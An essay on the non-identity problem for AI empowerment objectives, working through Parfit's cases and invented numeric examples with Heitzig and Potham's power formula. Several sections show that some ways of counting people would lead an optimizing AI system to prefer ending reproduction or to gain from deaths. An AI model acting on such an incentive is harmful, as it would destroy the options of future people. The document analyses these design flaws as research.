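# The non-identity problem for AI objectives that empower people across generations

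## Empowerment objectives and the non-identity problem

The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying what is wrong with a choice that leads to later people having worse lives, when those people would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with energy policy, population policy and family planning in mind. It also applies to empowerment objectives, a recently proposed kind of AI objective that rewards preserving or raising people's ability to reach many different goals, whatever their goals are. A system that acts on a large scale under such an objective changes both how much power later people have and which people exist. Whoever writes the part of the objective that concerns later generations has to decide whether a future in which people can do very little counts as a loss, given that no particular person in it could have had more power.

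### Power measured without knowledge of people's goals

One established way to make an AI system helpful is to have it learn what people want. In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the system starts out uncertain about a person's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the person prefers them) and infers it from the person's behaviour. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that this works only if a true utility function exists and the system can identify it. They argue that people's goals change and that behaviour is not enough to identify them. Their own system needs a model of how people would act under different possible goals and a structural understanding of how the world responds to actions, but it holds no beliefs about which goals people actually have.

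Empowerment objectives are attractive partly because a system can pursue them without knowing what people will want. An AI system that manages a family's savings, for example, can keep both moving abroad and paying for a degree possible without knowing whether the family will want either. A more defensive motive is the worry that automated decision-making will gradually take power away from people. Heitzig and Potham argue from stylised situations that a system with their objective would have incentives to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. These results are theoretical, and they leave empirical tests to a companion paper. They describe it as a working hypothesis that an objective with no information about people's actual goals could make a system useful as well as safe.

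The unit of individual power is the bit. Someone who can bring about any one of k outcomes for certain has log₂(k) bits, so four outcomes give 2 bits, eight give 3, and a single unavoidable outcome gives 0. Each further bit doubles the number of outcomes the person can choose among, so a person loses one bit when 32 outcomes fall to 16, and also when 4 fall to 2.

The outcomes of real choices are seldom certain, so Heitzig and Potham use probabilities. For each possible goal, they take the probability that the person would attain it (discounted for delay) and raise it to a power greater than 1. They then add the results over all goals and take the logarithm. They suggest 2 as the natural exponent, which means that a goal the person would attain half the time contributes a quarter as much to the sum as a certain one.

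Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed an older measure, also in bits, called empowerment, which is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the resulting states of the world. Roughly, this is the most that someone who saw only the result could learn about which action the person took. The two measures agree when outcomes are certain, so four sure outcomes give 2 bits on either. They can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person has two buttons, where the first produces outcome 1 or outcome 2 on a coin toss and the second produces outcome 3 or outcome 4. The result always reveals which button the person pressed, so the channel capacity is 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives 0 bits, because the person can attain each of the four outcomes with probability ½ at best, the squares of these probabilities add up to 1, and log₂(1) is 0. The person influences what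 happens but cannot count on getting any particular outcome. Heitzig and Potham prefer their measure because it reflects this ability to attain goals and allows for people's limited rationality. The difficulty about later generations arises on both measures, because both measure the power of a person in a given state of the world, and different states of the world contain different people.

### Who exists depends on when parents conceive

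The British philosopher Derek Parfit named the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the chapter "The Non-Identity Problem" is its standard statement. Parfit begins with what he calls the Time-Dependence Claim, that a person would in fact never have existed if their parents had not conceived them when they did. Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm cell out of millions. If conception had happened even a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm cell would almost certainly have fertilized the same egg, but philosophers might dispute whether the resulting child would have been the same person. Parfit therefore settled for a weaker version, on which a conception more than a month earlier or later would have produced someone else.

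If your mother had conceived a child in a different month, that child would not in fact have been you. This claim does not depend on any one theory of personal identity. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) considers a rival to the view that a person could only have come from his or her actual cells. On the rival view, if Plato's parents had remained childless and another Greek couple had had a son who wrote *The Republic*, that son would have been Plato. Someone who believes this can still agree that the child conceived in a different month would not in fact have been you.

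Ordinary events affect when children are conceived and by whom. Parfit's example was the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* reports a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange may have led to more than one million births, most of them of people who would very likely not exist if neither parent had taken part. According to *Persons in Prospect*, even changes as small as lower thermostats and fewer showers would have led to different couplings.

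So an AI system can change who is born just by suggesting a later train or a university in another city, if some of the people who take the suggestion then meet a different partner or conceive at a different time. A developer cannot avoid this effect by making the system more cautious, because even a cautious system leads to different people being born than would have been born without it.

Estimates differ on how quickly a policy replaces the people who would otherwise have been born. Adams (1979), in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, thought that after a few decades at most, an energy policy would leave virtually no new births that would have happened without it. Parfit allowed one or two centuries. The argument depends on this speed, which is an empirical matter, but neither offered a measurement. In the meantime, some later-born people would exist whichever policy a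 community chose, and their share shrinks as the effects spread, in Parfit's image, "like ripples in a pool".

The argument has two limits. First, Parfit did not think that changing who is conceived matters in itself. In most everyday choices, nobody can predict how the resulting people will fare, and he held that we can then treat the choice as though the same people would exist either way. The problem arises when we can predict a difference in how well later people live. Second, a choice can harm people who do not yet exist in the ordinary sense of making them worse off. In the 1983 article, a technician is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later the tank leaks and kills thousands. Parfit assumes that checking the tank would not have changed who was conceived, so these same people would have existed and escaped the leak if the technician had checked it.

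### Depletion and three claims that conflict

Parfit's main case has the other structure. A community must either conserve certain resources or use them up. Compared with Conservation, Depletion slightly raises the quality of life for the next two centuries and then greatly lowers it for many centuries, though the people of that later period still have lives worth living. In one version, Lesser Depletion, they live much better than we do now. In the other, Greater Depletion, they live about as well as people will on average over the next century.

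Depletion is not worse for people alive now, who gain a little from it. The people born after two centuries would never have existed under Conservation. Parfit considers two opinions about whether causing someone to exist can benefit that person. Those who think it cannot must still agree that a life worth living is no worse for someone than never existing. Those who think it can must say that Depletion benefits these later people. On either opinion, Depletion is worse for no one who ever lives, and a community that has thought this through knows it before choosing.

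The result is a clash between three claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents as intuitions that most people share. Applied to this case they are:

1. A choice is bad only if it is bad for someone.
2. Existing with a life worth living is not worse for a person than never existing.
3. Depletion is bad.

Given the facts about conception, the three claims cannot all be true. Parfit rejected the claim that what is bad must be bad for someone, because he found it very implausible that a great lowering of the quality of life would provide no moral reason against Depletion. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers who accept that the three claims conflict have rejected the same one, though a few accept that choices such as Depletion are not wrong.

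Using "her child" to mean whichever child a woman has does not solve the non-identity problem. Parfit imagines a 14-year-old girl who wants a baby now, and friends who urge her to wait because that would be better for her child. If "her child" means whichever child she ends up having, the friends are right, since a later child would get a better start in life. But once the baby is born, the phrase naturally refers to this boy, and waiting would not have been better for him, because he would not have existed. Parfit illustrates the ambiguity with a general who always makes his side the winning one, which could mean that he wins battles or that he changes sides whenever he is about to lose. The friends may well be right that the girl should wait, but they need to give a reason other than the familiar one that her choice harms somebody.

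Another reply is that any particular person's existence two centuries from now is extremely unlikely at the moment of choice, whichever policy the community adopts, so it is unclear that Depletion makes that person's existence more likely than Conservation does. According to the encyclopedia, some theorists use this point to argue that the choice harms later people after all, though it applies to only some of the cases. It hardly helps in the case of the 14-year-old, because waiting for years makes it practically impossible for her to have the same child. Partridge argues in *The Future* that since we can never know which individuals will live, we can only deal with future generations as a class. That seems right as a description of how anyone plans, but it doesn't explain why a loss to the class should count when no member of it has lost anything, which is what Parfit was asking.

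### Earlier and parallel statements

Parfit's 1976 paper *On Doing the Best for Our Children* gives a version of the argument. It compares a Long Term Policy with a Short Term Policy that is good for about three generations and much worse for several later ones. A principle that looks only at effects on particular people selects the Short Term Policy. The verdict disturbed Parfit less than the way the principle reached it. One might argue for giving the further future less weight than the present, but this principle gives the later collapse no weight.

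Other writers reached the same facts at about the same time. Schwartz (1978), in *Obligations to Posterity*, drew the most far-reaching conclusions from them. Carter, in *Can We Harm Future People?*, quotes a 1979 passage in which Schwartz grants that a distant society could be worse off without some policy even though none of its individual members would be. Carter adds that Schwartz did not think this could justify the policy either. Adams reached the facts through theology, while asking why God permits evil. He found a forerunner in Leibniz, who had told people who resented Adam and Eve's sin that they would not exist without it. Adams nevertheless thought that we should conserve fuel, chiefly out of concern for the kind of society our actions lead to. He also held that it can be right to impose net burdens on people alive now for the sake of a fairly distant future, even if no future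 individual would be worse off had they refused to bear them. Kavka, in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), stressed that the slightest change in the conditions under which people procreate changes who comes to exist. By 1984, writers broadly agreed on these facts but agreed very little about what follows from them.

### Same-number and different-number choices

Parfit sorted choices by whether they change which people will exist and how many. The technician who neglects the tank faces a same-people choice, in which the same people will exist either way. A same-number choice changes which people will exist but not how many. The 14-year-old's decision is an example if she will have one child whether or not she waits. A different-number choice changes how many people will exist.

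Same-number choices are easier because we can directly compare how well off the two groups would be. Suppose 1,000 people would have 2 bits of power each under one plan, and 1,000 other people would have 5 bits each under another. Anyone willing to compare different people will prefer the second plan, other things being equal. Now suppose the first plan would instead produce 3,000 people with 2 bits each. Its total is higher, at 6,000 bits against 5,000, but each person has less than half as much power as under the second plan. The method used for equal numbers doesn't settle whether to rank the plans by total or average power.

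Choices that change who exists but not how many people exist are uncommon, as Parfit remarked in 1983. An AI system that affects when people meet and whether they can afford a home will also affect how many children they have. An objective that works only when the number of people stays the same would therefore cover few of the decisions it is meant to guide, although same-number cases are still the clearest tests of an objective.

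### The puzzle restated for power

Parfit wrote mainly about the quality of life, but he also considered opportunities. He saw no objection to using up a resource if new technology gave our successors the same range of opportunities without it, a view close to an empowerment objective. He also observed that people who live after Greater Depletion have fewer opportunities than some earlier and some later generations, although they could not have had more.

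In a hypothetical case, an AI system runs much of a country's administration and can follow either of two plans. Under Delegation, it immediately takes over more decisions. People alive now gain time and services, but the skills and institutions that would let citizens change course gradually disappear. Under Retention, the system keeps those institutions working, but people alive now lose some of their options. In 200 years the population is 1,000 under either plan, and the two populations have no members in common.

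| Power of each person | Delegation | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 5 bits (32 outcomes) | 4 bits (16 outcomes) |
| People alive in 200 years | 2 bits (4 outcomes) | 5 bits (32 outcomes) |

Later people will have fewer options under Delegation, with 4 outcomes each instead of 32, but no individual among them will have fewer options than he or she would otherwise have had. The comparison of 4 with 32 outcomes is between groups of different people, as in an example from Parfit's 1976 paper, "children are taller now than they were a hundred years ago". Only the people alive now appear in both columns of the table, and each of them has one bit more under Delegation. An objective that only adds up gains and losses to individuals therefore chooses Delegation, and would do so even if the figure for later people were 0 bits.

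A designer can also settle the question without noticing. Suppose the system's model of the world gives each place in the future population a fixed number, so that "person 417" has 2 bits under one plan and 5 under the other. The calculation then counts the first plan as a loss of 3 bits to person 417, though a different person occupies that place under each plan. Parfit described a principle of this sort as treating a whole group of possible people as though it were one "honorary" actual person. The system's recommendation may be good, but it depends on comparing different people, a choice that nobody has stated or defended.

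Moving from welfare to power does remove one exception. Adams allowed that we may wrong future individuals if we make it more likely that their lives will be so miserable that one would wish, for their sake, that they had never existed. Heitzig and Potham define their measure so that individual power, in bits, never falls below zero. If we score never existing at 0 bits, since someone who never exists has no power, then nobody can have less power than if they had never existed, however little they can do. Counting losses to individuals therefore gives us even less reason to object to Delegation than to Depletion.

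The term that covers later people could take three main forms. A narrow person-affecting term counts a gain or loss only when the same individual exists in both outcomes and has more power in one of them. An impersonal term ranks outcomes by how much power people have, regardless of who they are. A wide person-affecting term counts gains and losses to people and allows that being brought into existence can itself benefit someone. It is modelled on principles that Parfit proposed in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017).

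## Deciding which people the objective counts

All three terms add up the power of everyone on a roster, the set of people the objective counts. When a system manages a family's savings, the roster is the family. When a system changes who is born, some people on the roster may exist under one plan but not another, so the designer has to decide what they add to the total under a plan in which they do not exist. Most published empowerment objectives do not face this problem because they measure the power of only the person the system assists.

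### Objectives that serve one person

Salge and Polani (2017) discussed robots that empower a single human. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), much of the work that followed looked for ways to estimate empowerment with less computation, since channel capacity is hard to compute. Du and colleagues (2020) used the spread of the end states that random behaviour leads to. Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a model to approximate empowerment by contrastive learning, in which the model learns to tell matching pairs of data from mismatched ones.

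Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a realistic product, a coding assistant. Their method takes a program that a person has already written, picks a random point in it, and finds the longest next stretch of text that a language model can predict well enough. It then trains the assistant to suggest that stretch and stop. The assistant therefore types the routine parts and leaves the real choices to the programmer. In a study with 18 participants, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline, although it made 38% fewer suggestions. The calculation includes only the programmer at the keyboard, not the program's later users or the colleagues who will have to maintain it.

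In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured what such an objective can do to someone it leaves out. They generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes into or out of the way. They trained the assistant either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under an assistant that acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of the worlds when the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when it inferred the user's goal, depending on what the assistant was able to do.

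One of these worlds resembles the situation of later generations. The bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant can move any box at any time. The assistant learns to leave this box in place, because the user's goal never appears in that corner and freeing the bystander never helps the user. The percentages come from 5×5 grids with simulated people, so they are poor evidence of how often this would happen in real deployments. But the same thing could happen whenever an objective gives no weight to a bystander.

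*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) argues that a safe AI system can simply empower us, without a detailed model of human values. Cannell grants that a system that empowers a narrow set of specific humans may try to end reproduction, which takes up far more of people's resources than sex does. He expects this tendency to break down as the target widens to humanity in general, but says much depends on how the system recognizes agents. Asked whether such a system would also work for animals, dead people or fictional beings, he answers "maybe yes", depending on how broad its conception of agency is.

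### Objectives that serve several people

More recently, researchers have begun to count people other than the user. Yang and colleagues ran a preliminary test of an assistant that maximizes the equally weighted sum of the user's and a bystander's empowerment. An assistant whose objective counted only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 generated worlds. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 worlds and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. Yang and colleagues point out that the problem doesn't determine what the weights should be. They also doubt that the approach would extend to many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know which actions each of them can take.

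*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the channel-capacity measure to any number of agents that affect one another. It treats each agent's actions as a signal to that agent's own future, and everyone else's actions as noise. The paper applies the method to two coupled pendulums and a simulated flock of 125. It also defines an altruistic agent, which maximizes the empowerment of one other agent that the designer specifies.

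Both projects use a fixed list of agents who are present from the start. The objective in Heitzig and Potham's August 2026 paper, which grew out of their 2025 paper, also uses a fixed list, but it has an explicit rule for combining many people's power over a long time. That rule makes it the best available starting point for a term about later generations.

### From one person's power to long-term power

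The objective has several layers. At the bottom is goal-attainment capability, C, the discounted probability that one person would attain one goal, which equals 1 if the goal already holds. Individual power, I, is the measure in bits described earlier, which combines C over all the person's possible goals. Present aggregate power, P, combines I over everyone on the roster:

P = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξI)

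Long-term aggregate power, L, combines P over all periods from now on. When there is no uncertainty about the future, and with the remaining parameter ρ (aversion to uncertainty) set to 1, it is:

L = −log₂ of the sum, over periods t, of γᵗ × 2^(−ηPₜ)

When ξ is 1, someone who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain contributes 1/k to the sum for P, and a smaller sum means more aggregate power. One person with 4 bits (16 outcomes) contributes 1/16, which gives a P of 4 bits. Four such people contribute 1/4 in total, so P is 2 bits. Sixteen bring the sum to 1 and P to 0, and with more than sixteen P is negative. P falls as the group grows, even though each person still has 16 outcomes to choose from, because P measures how little disempowerment there is in total, and a larger group of equally powerful people has more of it. Heitzig and Potham suggest reading P as negative aggregate disempowerment.

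The parameter ξ sets how strongly the objective protects the people with the least power. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it is enough to protect a person's last binary choice against any gain to one other person. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the total is above 1 however powerful the other becomes. Gains to two other people can still outweigh the loss, for example if each rises from 1 bit to more than 2. With ξ = 2, even gains to three others cannot outweigh it. The protection is milder for people with many options. If one of them loses an option, an equally powerful person must gain at least two to make up for it, or someone with twice as many must gain at least five.

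The parameter η works across periods as ξ works across people. The higher it is, the more a single bad period counts compared with several middling ones. The discount factor γ, which must lie between 0 and 1, sets how much less a period counts for each step into the future. Heitzig and Potham derive the upper limit on γ from an axiom of impatience, which says that moving power from a later period to an earlier one improves a trajectory. The axiom applies equally to delays within one person's life and delays that shift power from one generation to another.

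### What the axioms imply about additional people

Two of the axioms behind P matter most for later generations. Under axiom P1, anonymity, P depends only on how many people have each amount of power, not on who they are. If the people counted can change, anonymity settles the choice between Delegation and Retention, because a thousand people with 5 bits of power each give a higher P than a different thousand with 2 bits each.

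Under axiom P4 ("disempowerment focus"), adding an all-powerful person to the group leaves P unchanged. The motive is that disempowerment is the main worry, so the most powerful people should get hardly any weight. Under axiom P2, P rises whenever anyone's power rises. Together, the axioms imply that adding anyone with finite power lowers P. This includes every real newcomer, since they all have less power than the all-powerful person who would leave P unchanged.

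In the proof, P4 also sets to zero a constant that each person would otherwise add to the sum. This constant can't affect the ranking of two states with the same number of people, but when the number varies, it determines whether an extra person makes things better or worse. A suitable constant would create a critical level, an amount of power above which adding a person is an improvement. A designer who changes the constant therefore gives up P4 but keeps the same rankings whenever the population is fixed.

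T4, an axiom about time, has the same structure as P4. Under T4, adding a final period in which everyone is all-powerful does not change the long-term total.

Heitzig and Potham never apply the formula to a changing population. Their model fixes the set of humans at the start, and nobody joins or leaves it. They mention population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people, in one sentence near the end. There they write that such issues, along with the question of who counts as human, are likely to arise "in very large contexts". In 2025 they had written only that these issues might arise, as they might for any other approach to alignment. This limit is reasonable for a paper about how to measure and combine power. But a system that runs for decades at the scale of a country is already in such a context, and P4 already contains an answer about additional people,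 although Heitzig and Potham adopted P4 for another reason.

### Adding up lifetimes first

An appendix to the 2026 paper gives an alternative order of aggregation. The objective first calculates each person's lifetime power and then combines the results across people, rather than combining people within each period and then combining periods. Each person can have a separate discount factor, which might reflect life expectancy. This order seems better suited to the non-identity problem because it keeps track of individuals for longer.

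Heitzig and Potham combine power across people at each moment before combining it over time, for reasons they call pragmatic. A figure for aggregate power at each moment lets people reason about the balance between generations, and between humanity and AI. It can also serve as a reward signal for reinforcement learning, or as part of a constraint on what the system may do. Economists who study growth and climate policy also usually combine people first, whereas welfare philosophers more often start with lifetimes.

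With ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1 and a single discount factor, it makes no difference whether the formula combines people or lifetimes first, because both orders add up the same terms, one for each person in each period. With other values, the two orders give different results. If η is above 1, for example, combining people first penalizes a large generation by more than its size alone would, because the formula raises the whole generation's sum to the power η. Combining lifetimes first avoids this extra penalty. In both orders, a person who never lives adds nothing to the sum unless the designer puts that person on the roster.

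### Four options for two generations

A small hypothetical case shows how much depends on the roster. Four people are alive now, and after their deaths a later generation may follow, whose members depend on what the system does. It can follow one of four policies:

| Option | People alive now | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Spend | 4 people with 4 bits each | 4 people with 2 bits each |
| Save | the same 4 people with 3 bits each | 4 other people with 4 bits each |
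| Grow | the same 4 people with 3 bits each | 12 other people with 3 bits each |
| End | the same 4 people with 4 bits each | nobody |

The choice between Spend and Save is a same-number choice, like the one between Delegation and Retention. Grow and End change how many people there will be. No later person appears under more than one option, so there are 4 + 4 + 12 = 20 possible later people in all.

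The calculations use ξ = η = 1, ρ = 1 and γ = 0.9 per generation, and assume that everyone knows what each option will lead to. The rankings follow from Heitzig and Potham's formula but are not their claims. Heitzig and Potham leave this question open and do not work through any case of this kind.

Under Spend, each person alive now has 16 outcomes to choose among and contributes 1/16, which makes 0.25 for the four of them. Each later person has 4 outcomes and contributes 1/4, which makes 1, or 0.9 after discounting. The discounted sum is 1.15. L is minus the logarithm of this number, so lower sums are better. The same steps give the other entries for three different rosters:

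| Roster | Spend | Save | Grow | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever is alive at each time | 1.15 | 0.725 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| Every possible person | 15.55 | 15.125 | 9.05 | 18.25 |
| Only people alive now | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The row for every possible person gives 0 bits to anyone who does not exist. It leaves out the contributions of later people before their births and of present people after their deaths, which would add the same 23.6 bits to every option.

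### Counting whoever is alive at each time

Most designers would probably write down this roster first. It includes later people as soon as they exist and doesn't require a list of people who may never live. It also sensibly ranks Save (0.725) ahead of Spend (1.15) in the same-number choice, although no later individual would have more power under Save than he or she has under Spend. It can do this because anonymity lets the formula compare four people with four others.

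But End is the best option on this roster by a wide margin. Its later generation is empty, so it contributes nothing to the sum. Under axioms P4 and T4, a generation of all-powerful people would also contribute nothing, so the formula gives an empty world the same score as a world of people with unlimited power. On its own, the empty generation has a P of −log₂(0), which is infinite.

End has the lowest sum for all permitted values of ξ, η and γ, because people alive now have at least as much power under End as under any other option, and no later people add to the sum. A better future doesn't change this. If present people kept their 4 bits and four later people had 20 bits each, enough to choose among more than a million outcomes, the sum would be about 0.250003, which is still slightly worse than End. End would beat Save even if it left each person alive now with one bit less, because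 its sum would then be 0.5, compared with 0.725 for Save.

Heitzig and Potham's system maximizes only softly. It picks options at random but favours the better ones, with each option's probability proportional to its discounted sum raised to the power −β. With β set to 5, as in their 2025 experiment, the system would still choose End about 99.5% of the time.

Under this way of counting, widening the target does not remove the incentive to end reproduction, contrary to what Cannell expected. If the objective counts only present people, End ties with Spend. If it counts whoever is alive at each time, End wins, because later people now count and can only add to the sum.

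Deaths raise a similar problem. If one of four people with 4 bits each dies and is dropped from the roster, the sum for that period falls from 4/16 to 3/16, and P rises from 2 bits to about 2.4. An objective that counts only whoever is alive would therefore reward the system for the death. A fixed roster avoids this if the dead stay on it with 0 bits. The dead person then adds 1 to the sum, which rises to almost 1.2, and P falls below zero. This fits Cannell's remark that someone who is about to die has almost no empowerment.

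A designer might try to combine the two by adding people to the roster at birth and keeping them on it after death. That removes the reward for killing but increases the penalty for births, because everyone who is born contributes 1, the largest possible amount, in each period after they die.

### Counting every possible person

The designer could instead include everyone who might exist from the start and score them at 0 bits whenever they do not exist. This keeps the set of people fixed, as Heitzig and Potham's model requires. It is also more feasible than it sounds, because the system would need no data about particular individuals, born or unborn. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving people's possible goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general.

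The order is now Grow, Save, Spend, End. Someone who is never born contributes 1, and someone who is born with 3 bits contributes 1/8, so each such birth lowers the later generation's sum by 7/8. End comes last because all 20 possible later people stay at 0 bits. In the same-number choice, Save again ranks ahead of Spend.

Grow comes first mainly because of how many people it includes. Creating one person with a single bit of power takes ½ off the sum. Raising a person who will exist anyway from 2 bits to 4 takes off only 3/16, so doing this for two people still lowers the sum by less than one birth does. If Grow left its twelve people with just 1 bit each, its score would be 13.1, still comfortably better than the 15.125 of Save, under which four people have 4 bits each. A designer who adopts this roster to avoid the preference for an empty world gets a strong preference for a crowded one,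 because the roster treats someone who never exists like an existing person with no choices.

The score of 0 bits is a simplification, because the capability C looks ahead to later periods and includes goals that come about without any action by the person. A strict calculation would therefore credit people with some power before they are born, and might even credit people who are never born. Cannell points to a related difficulty, which is that a system must locate a person in a predicted course of events before it can estimate their empowerment there. Someone who exists only under Grow cannot be located under the other three options.

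The number of possible people also has no obvious limit. With η = 1, adding people who would not be born under any of the four options raises all four sums equally, so the order stays the same. But soft maximization depends on the ratios between the sums, and a large shared amount brings those ratios closer to 1. With β = 5 and the shared 23.6 included, the system would choose Grow about 47% of the time and End, the worst option, about 14% of the time. With another million never-born people on the roster, it would choose each option about a quarter of the time. A designer could raise β to compensate, but the right value would then depend on how many never-born people the designer listed.

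### Counting only people alive now

The third roster counts everyone who is alive when the system makes its decision. It is the closest of the rosters to a single-user objective, which counts only one person. Its practical advantages are that the system can observe these people and does not have to guess how many others there might be, and that the objective does not reward the system for changing the number of births to raise the total.

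Spend and End tie for first at 0.25, and Save and Grow tie for last at 0.5. Later people don't affect the result, so the system is indifferent between leaving four people with 2 bits each and leaving nobody. It would not give up anything to move from Spend to Save, even if the later people had 40 bits under Save.

Any small advantage to present people can break the tie. Suppose that having no children frees some time and money, so each of the four people can choose among 17 outcomes instead of 16. The sum for End then falls from 0.25 to about 0.235, and End becomes the best option. Cannell had this case in mind when he wrote about narrowly defined targets.

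The designer also has to decide when to update the list of people. If the list is fixed at deployment, people born afterwards never count, even as adults who live alongside the system. If the system draws up a new list for each generation, later people count once they are alive. But by then the system may already have followed Spend, so it would start protecting their power only after they had been left with 2 bits each and a generation with 4 bits was no longer possible.

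## Counting only gains and losses to the same individual: the narrow person-affecting term

All three rosters ran into trouble over what to add for people who do not exist under a given plan. The narrow term leaves such people out of the comparison. It compares two outcomes, A and B, by the following sum:

N(A, B) = the sum, over people who exist in both A and B, of (I in A − I in B)

Here I is individual power in bits. If the result is positive, A is better, and if it is negative, B is better.

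Only the four people alive now exist under more than one of the options Spend, Save, Grow and End. Each of them has 3 bits under Save and 4 under Spend, so N(Save, Spend) is 4 × (3 − 4) = −4, and the term favours Spend. The later people's 2 bits do not count against Spend, because those people do not exist under Save. For the same reason, Spend ties with End, and Save ties with Grow.

A roster of people alive now gives the same ranking, but the two rules differ when some later people would exist either way. The victims of Parfit's negligent technician would have existed whatever he did, so the narrow term counts their deaths, while a roster of people alive at the time does not. Suppose some of the four later people under Spend would also be born under Save, with 4 bits instead of 2. Each of them adds 2 bits to Save's score, so Save ties with Spend if there are two of them and leads by 2 bits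 if there are three. Because people who would exist either way become rarer with each generation, the narrow term gives less and less weight to later generations even without a discount factor.

### No one can complain of not having been created

The case for the narrow term starts from the thought that morality concerns what happens to people. Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan was that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If we decline to create someone who would have had a good life, no existing person is worse off. Thornley remarks in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that declining therefore looks like a victimless crime, and so perhaps like no crime at all, but goes on to argue against the person-affecting view.

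In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) asks whether a particular person would have an objection to an act from their own self-interested point of view. A stranger you leave to drown would have one. If you decline to press a button that would create Eve, who would have 60 happy years, she has no objection, because she will never exist to have a point of view. But if you press a button that creates Zeke, who will have 60 years of suffering, he does have an objection. This yields the procreation asymmetry, the view that we need not create happy people for the sake of their happiness but must not create miserable ones.

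Under an objective built on this idea, creating people neither raises nor lowers the system's score. This is a practical advantage because the system has no reason to fill the world with people, whereas it does when the roster includes every possible person. However, replacing welfare with power preserves only half of the asymmetry, because a measure that never falls below 0 bits cannot represent existence as bad for Zeke. A designer who wants the system to avoid creating miserable people needs a separate rule about suffering.

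### Whose gains and losses count

Supporters of person-affecting views disagree about whose interests matter. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley (2024) defines these as views on which the moral importance of someone's welfare depends on the person's temporal or modal status, which roughly means when they exist, or whether they exist in fact or under every option. A designer could count people alive now, people who will exist whatever the system chooses, or people who will actually exist.

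In the original test case, only the four present people exist under every option, so the first two groups are the same and Spend ties with End. Counting people who will actually exist gives the same result if we compare only people who exist in both outcomes. But suppose we score never existing at 0 bits. If the system chooses Spend, the people who actually exist have a total of 24 bits, and they would have had 12 under Save. If it chooses Save, the people who actually exist have 28 bits, and they would have had 16 under Spend. Whichever of these two plans the system chooses therefore scores higher than the other, so this method can't guide the choice between them beforehand.

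Melinda Roberts proposes a different view, variabilism, which gives everyone the same moral status, including people who never exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a loss matters fully if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome, and not at all if the person never exists there. The miserable child's loss therefore counts and the happy child's loss of existence does not, which explains the asymmetry without dividing people into those who matter and those who don't.

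The versions give different results when some later people would exist under more than one option. In the earlier variant, three of the four later people under Spend would also be born under Save, with 4 bits instead of 2. The table shows which option wins in this variant, first without End and then with it. For Roberts's view, the winner is the option with the smallest total shortfall, counting how far each person who exists under that option falls below the most power he or she could have had.

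| Which losses count | Spend or Save | Spend, Save or End |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to people alive now | Spend | Spend and End tie |
| Losses to people who exist under every option | Save | Spend and End tie |
| Losses to anyone, in outcomes where that person exists | Save | End |

In the second row, the three later people count while the choice is between Spend and Save. Once End is possible, there is an option under which they never exist, so their losses no longer count. The system would stop protecting them because it had found a way to prevent their births.

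In the third row, later people have 6 bits less under Spend than they could have had, and present people have 4 bits less under Save, but nobody who exists under End could have had more power. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which we can create no one, Amy at welfare 99 and Bobby at 100, or Amy at 100 and Bobby at 99. If we count only shortfalls, we should create no one, because each of the other options leaves Amy or Bobby with less welfare than they could have had. Parents expecting twins are arguably in this position, because even if they divide their time equally, each twin has less than he or she could have had. Roberts need not accept this conclusion, because her principle is only a necessary condition for one outcome to be worse than another, not an instruction to minimize losses. But a designer has to turn the principle into an instruction, and the obvious one, to minimize losses,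 leads to End.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The formula for N compares two options at a time, but this doesn't avoid these difficulties. In the same variant, Save beats Spend by 2 bits, Spend ties with End, and End beats Save by 4 bits. No ranking from best to worst fits these three results.

A smaller example makes the problem plainer. Three options contain two people each, drawn from three possible people, a, b and c:

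| Option | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 bits | 1 bit | does not exist |
| Y | does not exist | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Z | 1 bit | does not exist | 2 bits |

Only b exists under both X and Y, and b has one more bit under Y, so Y is better than X. Only c exists under both Y and Z, and c has one more bit under Z, so Z is better than Y. Only a exists under both Z and X, and a has one more bit under X, so X is better than Z. Pummer gives a version with welfare levels of 100 and 50, and says that Parfit presented this sort of case to the philosopher Larry Temkin in the 1980s.

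An objective function gives each outcome a number, and higher numbers are better. Here Y would need a higher number than X, Z a higher number than Y, and X a higher number than Z, which is impossible. Giving extra weight to people with little power does not change this, because each comparison depends on one person who has more power in one of the options.

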